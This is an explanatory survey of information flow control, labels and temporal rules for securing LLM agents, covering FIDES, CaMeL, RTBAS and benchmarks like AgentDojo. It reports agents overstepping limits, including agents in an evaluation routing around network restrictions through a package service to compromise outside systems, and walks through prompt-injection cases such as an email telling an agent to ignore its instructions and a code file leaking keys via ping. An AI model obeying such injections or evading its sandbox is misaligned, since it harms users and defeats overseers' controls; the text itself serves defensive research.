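# Information flow control and temporal constraints for LLM agents: what they guarantee and the labelling they require

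## How agents use tools, and what a guarantee about them would mean

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop where it can call tools, which are outside functions that read a mailbox, change a calendar or query a database. The model reads what each tool returns before choosing its next action. Companies use agents for customer support, office work and programming. Agents need access to data and systems to be useful, but that access also lets them leak private data or overwrite records.

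Two methods aim to rule out some of these failures. Information flow control labels data with who may read it and how far to trust it, then blocks tool calls that would send data to someone not allowed to read it or use untrusted data where trusted data is required. Temporal constraints restrict the order in which an agent may call its tools. Both depend on people to describe the data and write the rules before the agent runs.

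### The agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the usual loop. One pass through it goes like this:

1. The application assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool with its parameters.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
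3. The application parses the request and runs the tool, or declines to.
4. The application adds the tool's result to the conversation history.
5. The application sends the whole history back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

The model can only request a tool call. The application decides whether to carry it out, so it can check the call before executing it. The planner is the part of the application that queries the model to decide which tool to call next. The simplest planner passes on whatever call the model requests, without any check.

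The history marks each message as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool, but the application flattens all of it into one string before the model reads it. A line from an email that a tool fetched several steps ago ends up in the same string as the user's instructions and can influence every later decision.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this mixing. The attacker plants instructions in material that a tool will later return, such as a web page or a document, and hopes that the model will follow them. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, and does not need access to the model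 or the application.

### A leak without an attacker

Agents can do the same kind of damage unprovoked. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a user's calendar and resolves conflicts after each edit. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address.

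The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, at noon the next day. The agent finds a meeting with a colleague, Bob, in the same hour and offers to move it to three o'clock. The user agrees, so the agent moves the meeting and sends Bob an email whose title gives the medical appointment as the reason for the change.

Every call in this example was part of the agent's job. The harm came from one piece of text passing from the calendar into the arguments of `send_email`, which a review of either tool alone would not have revealed. Doshi and colleagues argue that the risk in agents comes more from such combinations than from single calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents discover and call tools, adds to this risk because it makes new tools easy to connect and their interactions hard to foresee.

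### Safeguards that lower the odds

Developers can make leaks and successful injections less likely in several ways. One is to train the model to resist injected instructions, and models have become better at this. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

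These are still measured rates. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair random sample of attacks and none succeeded, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be statistically plausible. Attackers also choose their attempts with the defence in mind, and one success may be enough for them.

Writing the rules into an agent's prompt does not guarantee that it will follow them. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, a shop's policy that refunds go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. When a simulated customer insisted on a PayPal refund for an order paid by credit card, the model tried to issue it.

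A developer can also have a second model judge each call. For the calendar agent, the judge would have to infer from an appointment's title that the email reveals something private, and it could also block harmless messages. Kamath and colleagues tested a judge model called DynaGuard on customer-service tasks, using open-weight models. Conformance, the share of runs in which the agent broke none of its stated rules, averaged 37.8% with no safeguard, 73.8% with DynaGuard, and 100% with Agent-C, their own system, which checks each call against formal rules.

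*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains why a judge model cannot close the remaining gap by itself. Nobody has a specification of which calls the judge will allow after which histories, so nobody can prove that it will always apply the policy. Attackers can also optimise one input against the agent and another against the judge, then combine them to get past both.

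### A monitor outside the model

The position paper's alternative is to treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program that may be hostile. A reference monitor, which is code outside the model that the agent cannot bypass, checks every tool call against a policy before it runs. The model can propose any call, but a forbidden call does not run, whether the proposal came from a malicious email, a misreading or some goal of the model's own.

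The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for this guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the isolation around the agent, the policy and the monitor. Information flow control adds the labels and the code that propagates them between pieces of data. The model is not part of the trusted computing base, and in general neither are the tools or their outputs.

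Two incidents in the same paper show how this base can fail. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but ran `ping` without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and pass them to `ping` as part of a domain name. Looking up that name sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled. The permission check worked as written, but its list of harmless commands wrongly included `ping`.

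The second incident had no outside attacker. OpenAI was running agents in internal evaluations with some of the models' own safeguards switched off and with restricted network access. The agents found that a shared service for downloading software packages would make internet requests for them. They used it to reach the internet and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The restriction on direct connections did not stop them because no check covered requests made through the package service.

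### The form of the guarantee

Guarantees from both families are therefore conditional. If the labels, rules and monitor are correct, no trace contains a pattern that the rules forbid. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls, with their arguments and results.

Such a guarantee can be proved by induction. Let τ be the trace so far and *c* the call that the model proposes. The monitor runs *c* only if τ followed by *c* is still free of the forbidden pattern X. The empty trace is free of X, and each permitted call keeps it so; hence every trace that the agent can produce is free of X. The proof does not depend on how the model chooses its calls, so the guarantee holds even if the model is weaker or under an attacker's influence. However, the monitor must be able to recognise X before the call runs.

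A proof of this kind does not establish that the rules capture what people meant by them, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists establishing this as an open research problem. The proof also does not show that the agent can get anything done, since a monitor that blocked every call would meet the same guarantee. Developers can send doubtful calls to the user for approval instead of refusing them, but users who see too many requests stop reading them.

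### One rule from each family

Doshi and colleagues derive two rules for the calendar agent from an analysis of what could go wrong for the people it affects.

Under the information flow rule, the details of an event must be kept from everyone who does not attend it. Anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient. Bob is not an attendee of the medical appointment, so the monitor blocks the email to him that mentions it, unless the user has explicitly agreed to the disclosure.

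The temporal rule requires one `send_email` to every attendee directly after each call to `update_event`. A monitor can enforce much of this by refusing all other calls while a required email is unsent. But it cannot make the model write the email, so a run that stops after the update needs separate handling.

The email that embarrassed the user complied with the temporal rule, which doesn't restrict what a notice contains. The information flow rule would allow an agent to move the meeting and tell nobody. An agent that follows both rules can still do what the user wanted by sending Bob the new time without the reason.

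The rules also require the monitor to have different information. To apply the temporal rule, it needs the list of past calls and the attendees of each event. To apply the information flow rule, it needs the source of an email's content, and the whole calendar may already be in the model's context when the model writes that email.

### Two benchmarks

How much work an agent still completes under such rules is a matter for experiment, and two benchmarks recur in the experiments.

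*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection in four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together they have 74 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases, including 240 from the workspace, which has 40 tasks and 6 goals. Each case places the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the environment's state to see what the agent did, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging the result.

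AgentDojo reports three scores:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks;
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Some of the additions, which involve mass data theft, came from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government version. AgentDyn, a newer and similar benchmark, has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases. The experiments in *AutoDojo* (2026) used AgentDyn but left out CaMeL, a defence that runs the model's plans through a policy-enforcing interpreter. CaMeL would have needed extensive policies written for each set of tasks. AgentDojo's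 attack success rate counts only attackers' goals, so the email to Bob would not affect it.

The other benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), tests whether an agent can serve customers while following company policy. Its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks contain no injected instructions. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools that read and change the company's database. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the state that a correct run would have left. *τ-bench* also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all *k* attempts. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a pass^8 of about 43%.

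Later versions added a telecom domain, in which the customer also has tools, and then a banking domain. *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, which created the original benchmark, also corrected many of the older tasks. Harbor's *tau3-bench* lists 375 tasks across the four domains. The benchmark still has faults. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that some tasks are unsolvable and that the method of combining scores overstates some models' performance. Results from different versions are not directly comparable.

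The scoring has a further weakness for work on temporal constraints. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can earn full marks on a task even if it broke a rule. For example, if it looks up an order before checking who is asking, the database ends up the same as if it had checked first. Kamath and colleagues therefore score conformance separately, by testing the trace of calls against the rules.

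## How labels are attached to data, combined and checked

The monitor checks the email to Bob using confidentiality labels, which specify who may read the data, and integrity labels, which specify how far to trust it. Anything the agent derives from labelled data gets a label computed from the labels of its sources.

### The lattice

The rules for this computation come from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), which sets out the structure a set of labels must have for a computer to enforce it consistently. In today's notation, A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and A ⊔ B is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B.

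Most of the structure follows from asking what a program could do in several steps:

- If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C, because a program could make the two moves one after the other.
- A ⊔ B must be at least as restrictive as A and as B. Otherwise a program that may store the sum a + b could set b to zero and so store a where a does not belong.
- A ⊔ B must be no more restrictive than that. If a program may copy both a and b to C, it can combine them there, so the rules should also let the combination flow to C.

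The last two conditions make A ⊔ B the least upper bound, or join, of A and B. A finite set of labels with such an order, a join for every pair and a lowest label is a lattice. Because the join is the least upper bound, several pieces of data may flow to a place together exactly when each may flow there separately, so a monitor can join their labels and make a single check.

For agents, Costa and colleagues start with two small lattices. In the confidentiality lattice, public ⊑ secret, so anything derived from a secret is secret. In the integrity lattice, trusted ⊑ untrusted, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

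Richer labels name people. A confidentiality label can be the set of users who may read the data, and then the join is the intersection of the sets. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read a budget, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read a staffing plan. A summary that draws on both has the label

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

Alice may not read the summary because it could reveal the staffing plan, and Dan may not because it could reveal the budget. A label is more restrictive when it allows fewer readers. If two sources have no reader in common, nobody may receive output that an agent derives from both.

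An integrity label can likewise be the set of users who may have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union, so if the same two groups could edit the two documents, any of the four people may have influenced the summary.

A product label pairs an integrity label with a confidentiality label, and the two are joined separately. For example, (trusted, {Alice, Bob}) joined with (untrusted, everyone) gives (untrusted, {Alice, Bob}). An agent that reads a public web page therefore loses its trusted status, but the set of people it may write to does not shrink. If it reads a trusted colleague's private note instead, it stays trusted but the set shrinks.

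### The agent loop with labels

Taint tracking is the practice of carrying labels along while a program runs. Costa and colleagues add it to the usual agent loop as follows:

1. The system instructions and the user's request enter the history. By default they are trusted and public.
2. The planner keeps one label for the whole history, the context label, which is the join of the labels of all its messages.
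3. When the planner queries the model, the loop gives the model's output the joined label of everything in the prompt, including the tool descriptions.
4. If the output is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument take that label.
5. The loop checks the labelled call against the policy. If the call fails, the run stops.
6. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and all stored data that the tool may read. Anything the tool may write gets the same label.
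7. The planner adds the result to the history and raises the context label accordingly.

New labels enter at step 6, from data that somebody has labelled beforehand. This step also prevents an agent from removing a label by saving data and reading it back, provided that the data returns with a label at least as strict as the one it was saved with. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of tools that break this condition, because `send_message` accepts private data and `read_sent_messages` returns old messages as public. An agent could send the user a private note, read it back as public and then forward it to anyone.

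### How much data one label covers

Tools usually return structured data, such as a list of emails, each with a sender, subject and body. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, a label on any part of this structure covers everything below it, so a developer can label a whole mailbox at once or every field separately. Zhong and colleagues suggest treating an email's subject and content as untrusted, since an outsider can write anything there, while the sender field might count as trusted because it has to fit a strict format. For web agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labelling text by the site it came from.

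*Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, labels each file and each network endpoint, but joins the labels of all the shell's inputs into one label for the shell. It does not distinguish between two pages from the same endpoint. Flowsh stores the labels with the files so that they outlast a single command, and it discards any labels that the shell itself tries to write.

*SPA* (2026) labels each variable in a plan that the agent writes in advance. Before admitting a tool step, it joins the labels of the step's arguments with a "program-counter" label, which covers the data that decided whether the plan would reach this step. Denning traces this device to an abstract machine by Fenton and explains that it is needed because a statement such as "if a = 0 then b := 0" can reveal something about a through b, even though it never copies a.

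Fine-grained labels help only while software keeps the labelled pieces apart. Once the model reads a message's trusted sender and untrusted body in the same prompt, step 3 joins their labels.

### Two basic policies

Costa and colleagues give two policies for the check at step 5:

- **Consequential actions:** a call with consequences may run only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
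- **Confidentiality:** a call that sends data may run only if everyone who will receive the data is among its permitted readers.

A call that sends an email can be in one of four situations. A developer can require the call to satisfy a specific one of the two policies, both, or at least one.

| Context and recipients | Consequential actions alone | Confidentiality alone | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
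| Trusted context, permitted readers | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| Trusted context, other recipients | runs | blocked | blocked | runs |
| Untrusted context, permitted readers | blocked | runs | blocked | runs |
| Untrusted context, other recipients | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The confidentiality policy alone does not stop prompt injection. An attacker's text can still make the agent send a false message to a colleague. It can also make the agent delete a file, which sends no data to anyone. The policy does limit the damage, because the attacker cannot use a tool call to send data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

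With the consequential-actions policy alone, untrusted text cannot trigger such calls, but a call from a trusted context may send data to anyone. Costa and colleagues describe this as a form of robust declassification, which is a deliberate release of confidential data that an attacker cannot cause. Requiring each call to satisfy at least one policy has the same property, because a call that fails the confidentiality check must then come from a trusted context. It also lets an agent that has read untrusted text write to permitted readers, so an injection can again make it send them false messages.

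Robust declassification assumes that a release from a trusted context is intentional. The email that told Bob about the medical appointment violates this assumption if the user wrote every calendar entry herself, because the context was then trusted throughout and the model disclosed the appointment by mistake. Only the confidentiality policy would have blocked that email. A developer who worries about the model's own errors as well as attackers needs both policies, but this combination blocks the most calls.

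### One outside email

Suppose Alice asks her agent to find the room for today's meeting in her inbox and then tell Carol that she is running late. The developer requires a trusted context for `send_message`.

1. Alice's request is trusted, and so is the context.
2. The agent calls `read_emails`, which returns two messages from colleagues, labelled trusted, and a newsletter from outside, labelled untrusted.
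3. The planner adds all three to the history. The context label becomes trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.
4. The model finds the room and proposes a message to Carol: "Alice is running ten minutes late."
5. The call inherits the untrusted label, and the monitor blocks it.

The newsletter contained no attack, and the message to Carol used nothing from it. But a join never makes a label less restrictive, so the context stays untrusted for the rest of the conversation and the monitor blocks every later call that requires a trusted context. This gradual tightening is called label creep. If the agent had written to Carol before opening the inbox, both parts of the request would have succeeded.

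Label creep also affects confidentiality labels. When the agent with the calendar calls `list_events`, the medical appointment enters the context with a label that lets only the user read it. From then on, the monitor blocks every email to Bob, including the harmless one that gives only the new time.

One response is to keep such data out of the planner's context, for instance by storing it in variables, which the next section covers. The other is to let the data in but give the output only the labels of the inputs the model used, which requires a way to identify those inputs.

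### Why a model's output is hard to label precisely

In an ordinary program, the code shows which values depend on which others. In the line `c := a + b`, c needs the labels of a and b and no others. When a function's code is missing, an analyst can often use a summary of which inputs reach its output. Xu and Meng (2026) point out in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* that calls to language models have no such summary.

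It is hard to tell from inspecting a language model which labels its output should carry. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GIF* that any input token may influence any output token. If every influence must be labelled, however small, nearly everything ends up with every label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through language models an open problem and treats joining all the input labels as the only safe assumption for now.

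It is tempting to measure each input's influence and drop the labels of those that score low. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, proved that the usual measurements cannot establish that an input had no effect, and checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Each measurement fails in its own way:

- **Attention** is the mechanism by which a transformer, the usual kind of language model, moves information from one position in the text to another. A small change to an input can affect the output only along a route of attention. But a model can attend heavily to text that it does not use, and only faintly to text that decides the answer.
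- **Sensitivity** is how much the output probabilities move when the input changes slightly. The measure contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the token that the model produced. When the model is almost certain, the measure is close to zero even for the input that made it certain.
- **Removal** means deleting an input to see whether the output changes. If the same fact appears twice, deleting either copy changes nothing, so both copies look irrelevant.

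These failures are not rare. For one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, the alternatives to the chosen tokens had a combined probability of less than 1% on average. Joining the labels of all inputs is less wasteful in some settings than the agent examples suggest. In model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects, Xu and colleagues found that only 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output.

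### Running the model again on fewer inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, avoid having to trust the measurement. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt x and all the retrieved documents C to get an answer y.
2. For each less restrictive label L′, keep only the documents that L′ allows, written C|L′, and compute how much less likely the model finds the same answer y.
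3. Accept L′ if the loss is within a tolerance λ, that is, if U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ. U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model.
4. Run the model again on C|L′ alone, and return the new answer with the label L′.

The fourth step provides the safety, because the model writes the new answer without reading the dropped documents. This holds even if the estimate was wrong or a dropped document contained an injection, though the answer may be worse if a dropped document mattered. The safety depends on correct document labels. The dropped documents also keep a weaker, indirect influence, because the first answer draws on every document and helps decide which ones the second run sees.

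In one example, a web search for the population of New York returns a trusted page saying 8.4 million and an untrusted page saying about 8 million. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the answer can be trusted. The procedure also gives organisations a natural way to endorse information. Once a trusted administrator repeats what an untrusted page advised, the untrusted page is no longer needed.

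The tests used Llama-2, an old model family. Of 40 short agent conversations, 20 allowed a less restrictive label. The procedure found it in 17 of these with the 7-billion-parameter model and in 19 with the 70-billion one. Asking the model which documents had mattered worked in 9 and 16, respectively. The procedure did worse on news articles. Among 647 questions where a less restrictive label was possible, it found one for 57% with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed the label with the smaller model, it had dropped a document that the reference answer needed.

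Safety therefore requires extra model calls and sometimes leads to a poorer answer. The number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents if every combination has its own label, but it stays small with two levels. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the procedure from finding a better label, which makes the agent less useful without breaching the policy.

### RTBAS: redact first, then act

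RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, applies a related idea to every step of an agent. Before the model chooses its next tool call, a screener marks the regions of the history that the choice depends on. RTBAS joins the labels of those regions and redacts every region that the joined label does not cover. The model then chooses the call based on the redacted history. If the tool's policy does not allow the joined label, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the call.

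In the example with Carol, a good screener would mark Alice's request and the colleagues' emails as relevant, but not the newsletter. RTBAS would then hide the newsletter, so the label would stay trusted and the message would go out.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a judge model, GPT-4o, which reads the history, divided into numbered regions, and picks out the relevant ones. The other lets the agent draft its next message, then uses attention weighted by sensitivity in a small open model to compute how strongly the draft depends on each region. A small neural network turns these scores into a yes-or-no decision on relevance. The team trained this network on 40 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark they also used to test the full system. The network classified 81% of its own test data correctly.

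Redaction limits the effect of the screener's errors, whose 19% rate would be far too high for a security check. If the screener overlooks an untrusted region, RTBAS hides it and the model has to work without it. If the screener marks too much, the user gets an unnecessary request.

On AgentDojo's attack cases, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. For this test, it skipped any call that would have needed confirmation. The share of tasks completed under attack fell by less than 1% with the judge and by 3% with the attention screener; without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%. In the Slack environment, agents completed only 22% and 33% of the tasks with the two screeners when there was no attack. Many of those tasks require the agent to read an outside website and act on what it says, so no screener can remove their dependence on untrusted data.

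The guarantee did not cover one workspace case, in which RTBAS did not track a possible injection in text that was labelled as the user's own and therefore trusted.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored card. Asking before every call led to needless requests in 11 of them. The judge cut this to 3 and the attention screener to 6, but with either screener, there were 4 cases where the system silently hid private data that the task needed. The judge assigned exactly the right labels to 70% of calls. The attention screener did so for 57%, about the same as assuming that every call reveals every secret in the context. Both screeners roughly doubled the time and cost of a banking task.

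### Measuring the flow instead

Two methods from 2026 leave the model's output unchanged and only decide which labels to attach to it. This avoids a second run, but wrongly dropping a label is then a security error, because the output may contain the data that label covers.

Štorek and colleagues measure flow in bits. Their example is an agent that screens job applicants, and a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. They estimate that 82 bits flow from the injected text into the recommendation, against 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the rest. For a stretch of text T, the measure is

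GIF(T) = ½ log det(I + τM),

where I is the identity matrix, M describes how strongly the next-token probabilities react to small changes in T, and τ sets the size of those changes. A Lean proof shows that the true flow is at most this value plus an error that shrinks faster than τ.

The proof covers only slight shifts in the numbers that represent T, around one fixed prompt. The bound does not extend to the much larger change an attacker makes by replacing one sentence with another. As a detector, GIF caught nearly all the harmful flows in three agent benchmarks. A cheap judge model can then filter out the false alarms, but this brings back a component that nobody can verify.

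Xu and colleagues got much weaker results from their own implementation of GIF. They set every method's threshold so that it would miss 5% of true flows overall. All of GIF's misses fell in the fifth of cases where the model was most confident, where it missed 27.4% of true flows. One team used data from ordinary applications and the other from agents under attack, so both results may be right. Still, the factor of 1 − p predicts this pattern of misses.

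Sightline measures the model's attention from the output to each input and uses patterns learned from labelled examples to judge which inputs were actually used. Its threshold is calibrated on examples from other projects so that the chance of missing a true flow, averaged over model calls, stays below a chosen level. In its developers' tests on four models, with that level set at 1%, Sightline removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels. The attention signals from RTBAS, without its redaction, removed 15–29% at the same level, and GIF removed at most 12%.

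The team also replayed 120 tool-call steps from AgentDojo runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack. With a 5% miss rate allowed, Sightline removed half of the label creep. A policy that blocks consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

With only 34 calls, a true failure rate of up to about 8% would still be plausible. The calibration also assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker has reason to write text that breaks this assumption, and those who wrote the recorded attacks had no chance to adapt them to Sightline.

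The two approaches could be combined. Siddiqui and colleagues note that other estimates of influence can replace theirs. If Sightline were used to choose which inputs to drop and the model then ran again without them, a missed flow would lead to a worse answer instead of a leak, but the model would have to run a second time.

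## Keeping untrusted data away from the planner

A developer can prevent label creep by storing restricted data in variables and showing the planner only the variable names. If a task requires reading the contents, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads them.

### Names instead of contents

Simon Willison proposed this division of work in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email, but would not obey a stranger's email telling it to delete everything in his mailbox.

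With two models, the request about Julia's email runs like this:

1. The planner calls the email tool. The application stores the email as `email_1` and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to list the action items in `email_1`. The application stores the answer as `items_1`.
3. The planner calls the to-do tool with `items_1` as the argument. The application replaces the name with the contents just before the tool runs.

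If the email contains a hidden instruction, only the quarantined model reads it. That model may return a false list, but it cannot delete anything, and the planner never sees the list.

The attacker can still influence the values the planner passes along. Suppose the user says, "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting." The quarantined model has to find the document's name in the meeting notes, so anyone who can edit the notes can make the agent send Bob a different document. The agent makes the same calls in the same order as it would without the attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a data-flow attack.

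### A plan written as code

The request about Bob comes from Willison's 2025 post on CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Debenedetti and colleagues, who had also built AgentDojo, introduced CaMeL that year. Willison welcomed it partly because it fixed a flaw in his own pattern.

In CaMeL, the planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes the whole plan as a Python program before any tool runs. For the request about Bob, the program might be:

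```
notes = read_last_meeting_notes()
name  = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
doc   = find_document(name)
bob   = find_contact("Bob")
send_email(to=bob, attachment=doc)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. These records are the "capabilities" in the name. They propagate as labels do, and the interpreter checks the arguments of each tool call against a policy for that tool. If an attacker has edited the notes to name a salary file, the program still reaches `send_email`, but a policy that lets documents go only to their permitted readers blocks the call unless Bob is allowed to read that file.

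The program limits which calls can happen, and the policies limit which values those calls can carry. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the first property control-flow integrity, which means the agent follows a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which existing branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new call.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, in tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler safeguards, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. The three safeguards were removing tools the task does not need, marking untrusted text as untrusted, and repeating the user's request after that text.

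Because CaMeL plans in advance, its planner must write code to process results it has not seen, so developers have to document the exact format of every tool's output. If a result shows that the task needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can take it, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the planner anticipated. *SPA* adds that CaMeL's policies can express more than label comparisons can, but that CaMeL's guarantee depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete.

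### Hiding only what would raise the label

FIDES, the planner Costa and colleagues built on their labelled agent loop, still chooses one call at a time. It hides a value only if reading it would change the context label, so more data reaches the planner than in Willison's pattern.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label ℓ of each part with the context label *c*. If ℓ ⊑ *c*, the planner can read the part without changing the context label, because ℓ ⊔ *c* = *c*. Otherwise, FIDES stores the part and its label in a new variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

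In the example of Alice's inbox, FIDES would show the planner the colleagues' trusted emails and replace the newsletter with a variable, so the message to Carol would go out.

Variables also allow more precise policies, because a variable's contents keep their own label when the planner passes the variable to a tool. A developer can therefore require a trusted recipient for `send_message` while allowing untrusted text in the message, such as the result of a web search.

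### Answers of limited size

Sometimes the planner needs information about a hidden value to choose its next call. It can call `inspect`, which puts the variable's contents into the context and raises the context label. To reveal less, it can first use `query_llm` to have the quarantined model answer a question about the variable in a fixed format. Constrained decoding enforces the format by preventing the model from producing tokens that would break it.

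FIDES makes the format part of the answer's label. The formats form a lattice ordered by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 bits for three options. Free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore accept an answer labelled (untrusted, bool) where it would reject one labelled (untrusted, string). Accepting the answer is a limited form of endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted.

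Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Suppose one email proposes Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie.

1. `read_emails(number=3)` returns untrusted emails. FIDES stores them as `#read_emails_0`, so the context stays trusted.
2. `query_llm` asks whether `#read_emails_0` contains a meeting request and requires a Boolean answer. FIDES stores the answer, "true", as `#query_llm_0` with the label (untrusted, bool). The planner has not seen it yet.
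3. `inspect(#query_llm_0)` shows the planner the word "true". The context now contains one untrusted yes-or-no answer.
4. `query_llm` extracts the date, time and participants from `#read_emails_0`. FIDES stores them as `#query_llm_1`, which the planner does not open.
5. `set_event(#query_llm_1)` creates the event.

If the answer at step 3 is "false", the planner stops there.

A strict policy would block step 5, because untrusted data influenced the decision to create an event. The developer has to allow this influence explicitly, on the grounds that a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection. Whoever wrote one of the emails can still put a false meeting in the calendar by making the answer "true" and choosing the event's details, but they cannot use that answer to instruct the planner to forward the mailbox to a stranger.

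The type limits each answer separately. The join of two Boolean labels is still Boolean, so ten inspected answers could bring in ten bits of untrusted information under the same label as a single answer. To limit the whole run, a developer would need a policy that counts the answers.

### Tasks that depend on the data

Costa and colleagues classify tasks by whether the planner has to look at the data. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contains. Otherwise, it is data-dependent.

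The team also separated data-independent tasks that need a quarantined model from those that do not. The table gives an example of each kind and its share of AgentDojo's tasks in each environment.

| Kind of task | Example | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, variables only | Send the top three emails to someone on Slack | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
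| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Send a summary of the top three emails | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | Create an event if an email requests a meeting | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Data-dependent tasks are hard to secure because the right tool call depends on text that an attacker may have written. The planner has to see the text to choose the call, but seeing it lets the attacker influence the choice. Limited answers help when the planner can list the options in advance, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

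They help much less when a user asks the agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do app, since those tasks could call for almost any tool. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks also require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The user has told the agent to follow instructions found in the data, and a label on the file cannot separate the instructions the user expects from those an attacker has added.

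### FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have since surpassed. They treated a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. The injected text specified exactly which tools the agent should call.

With the basic planner and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against GPT-4o. FIDES without checks allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable that contained an attack. A safeguard that removed unneeded tools before the run allowed 20. With policy checks on, no injection succeeded against either FIDES or the basic planner. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding data was meant to let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on.

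These counts follow a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded 20 successes against the basic planner with checks and 3 against FIDES with checks. The team excluded three kinds of case:

- calls that the policy had in fact blocked;
- actions that the policy allowed, such as adding a calendar event with no participants;
- attacks that only changed the agent's answer, for example by making it praise a particular destination.

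The result therefore shows that no attack broke the policy, which is weaker than showing that no attacker achieved anything. The policy also had a gap for payments, because it required the decision to pay to be trusted but ignored the labels of the arguments. If a user told the agent to pay a bill, an attacker who had changed the account number on the bill could have received the money.

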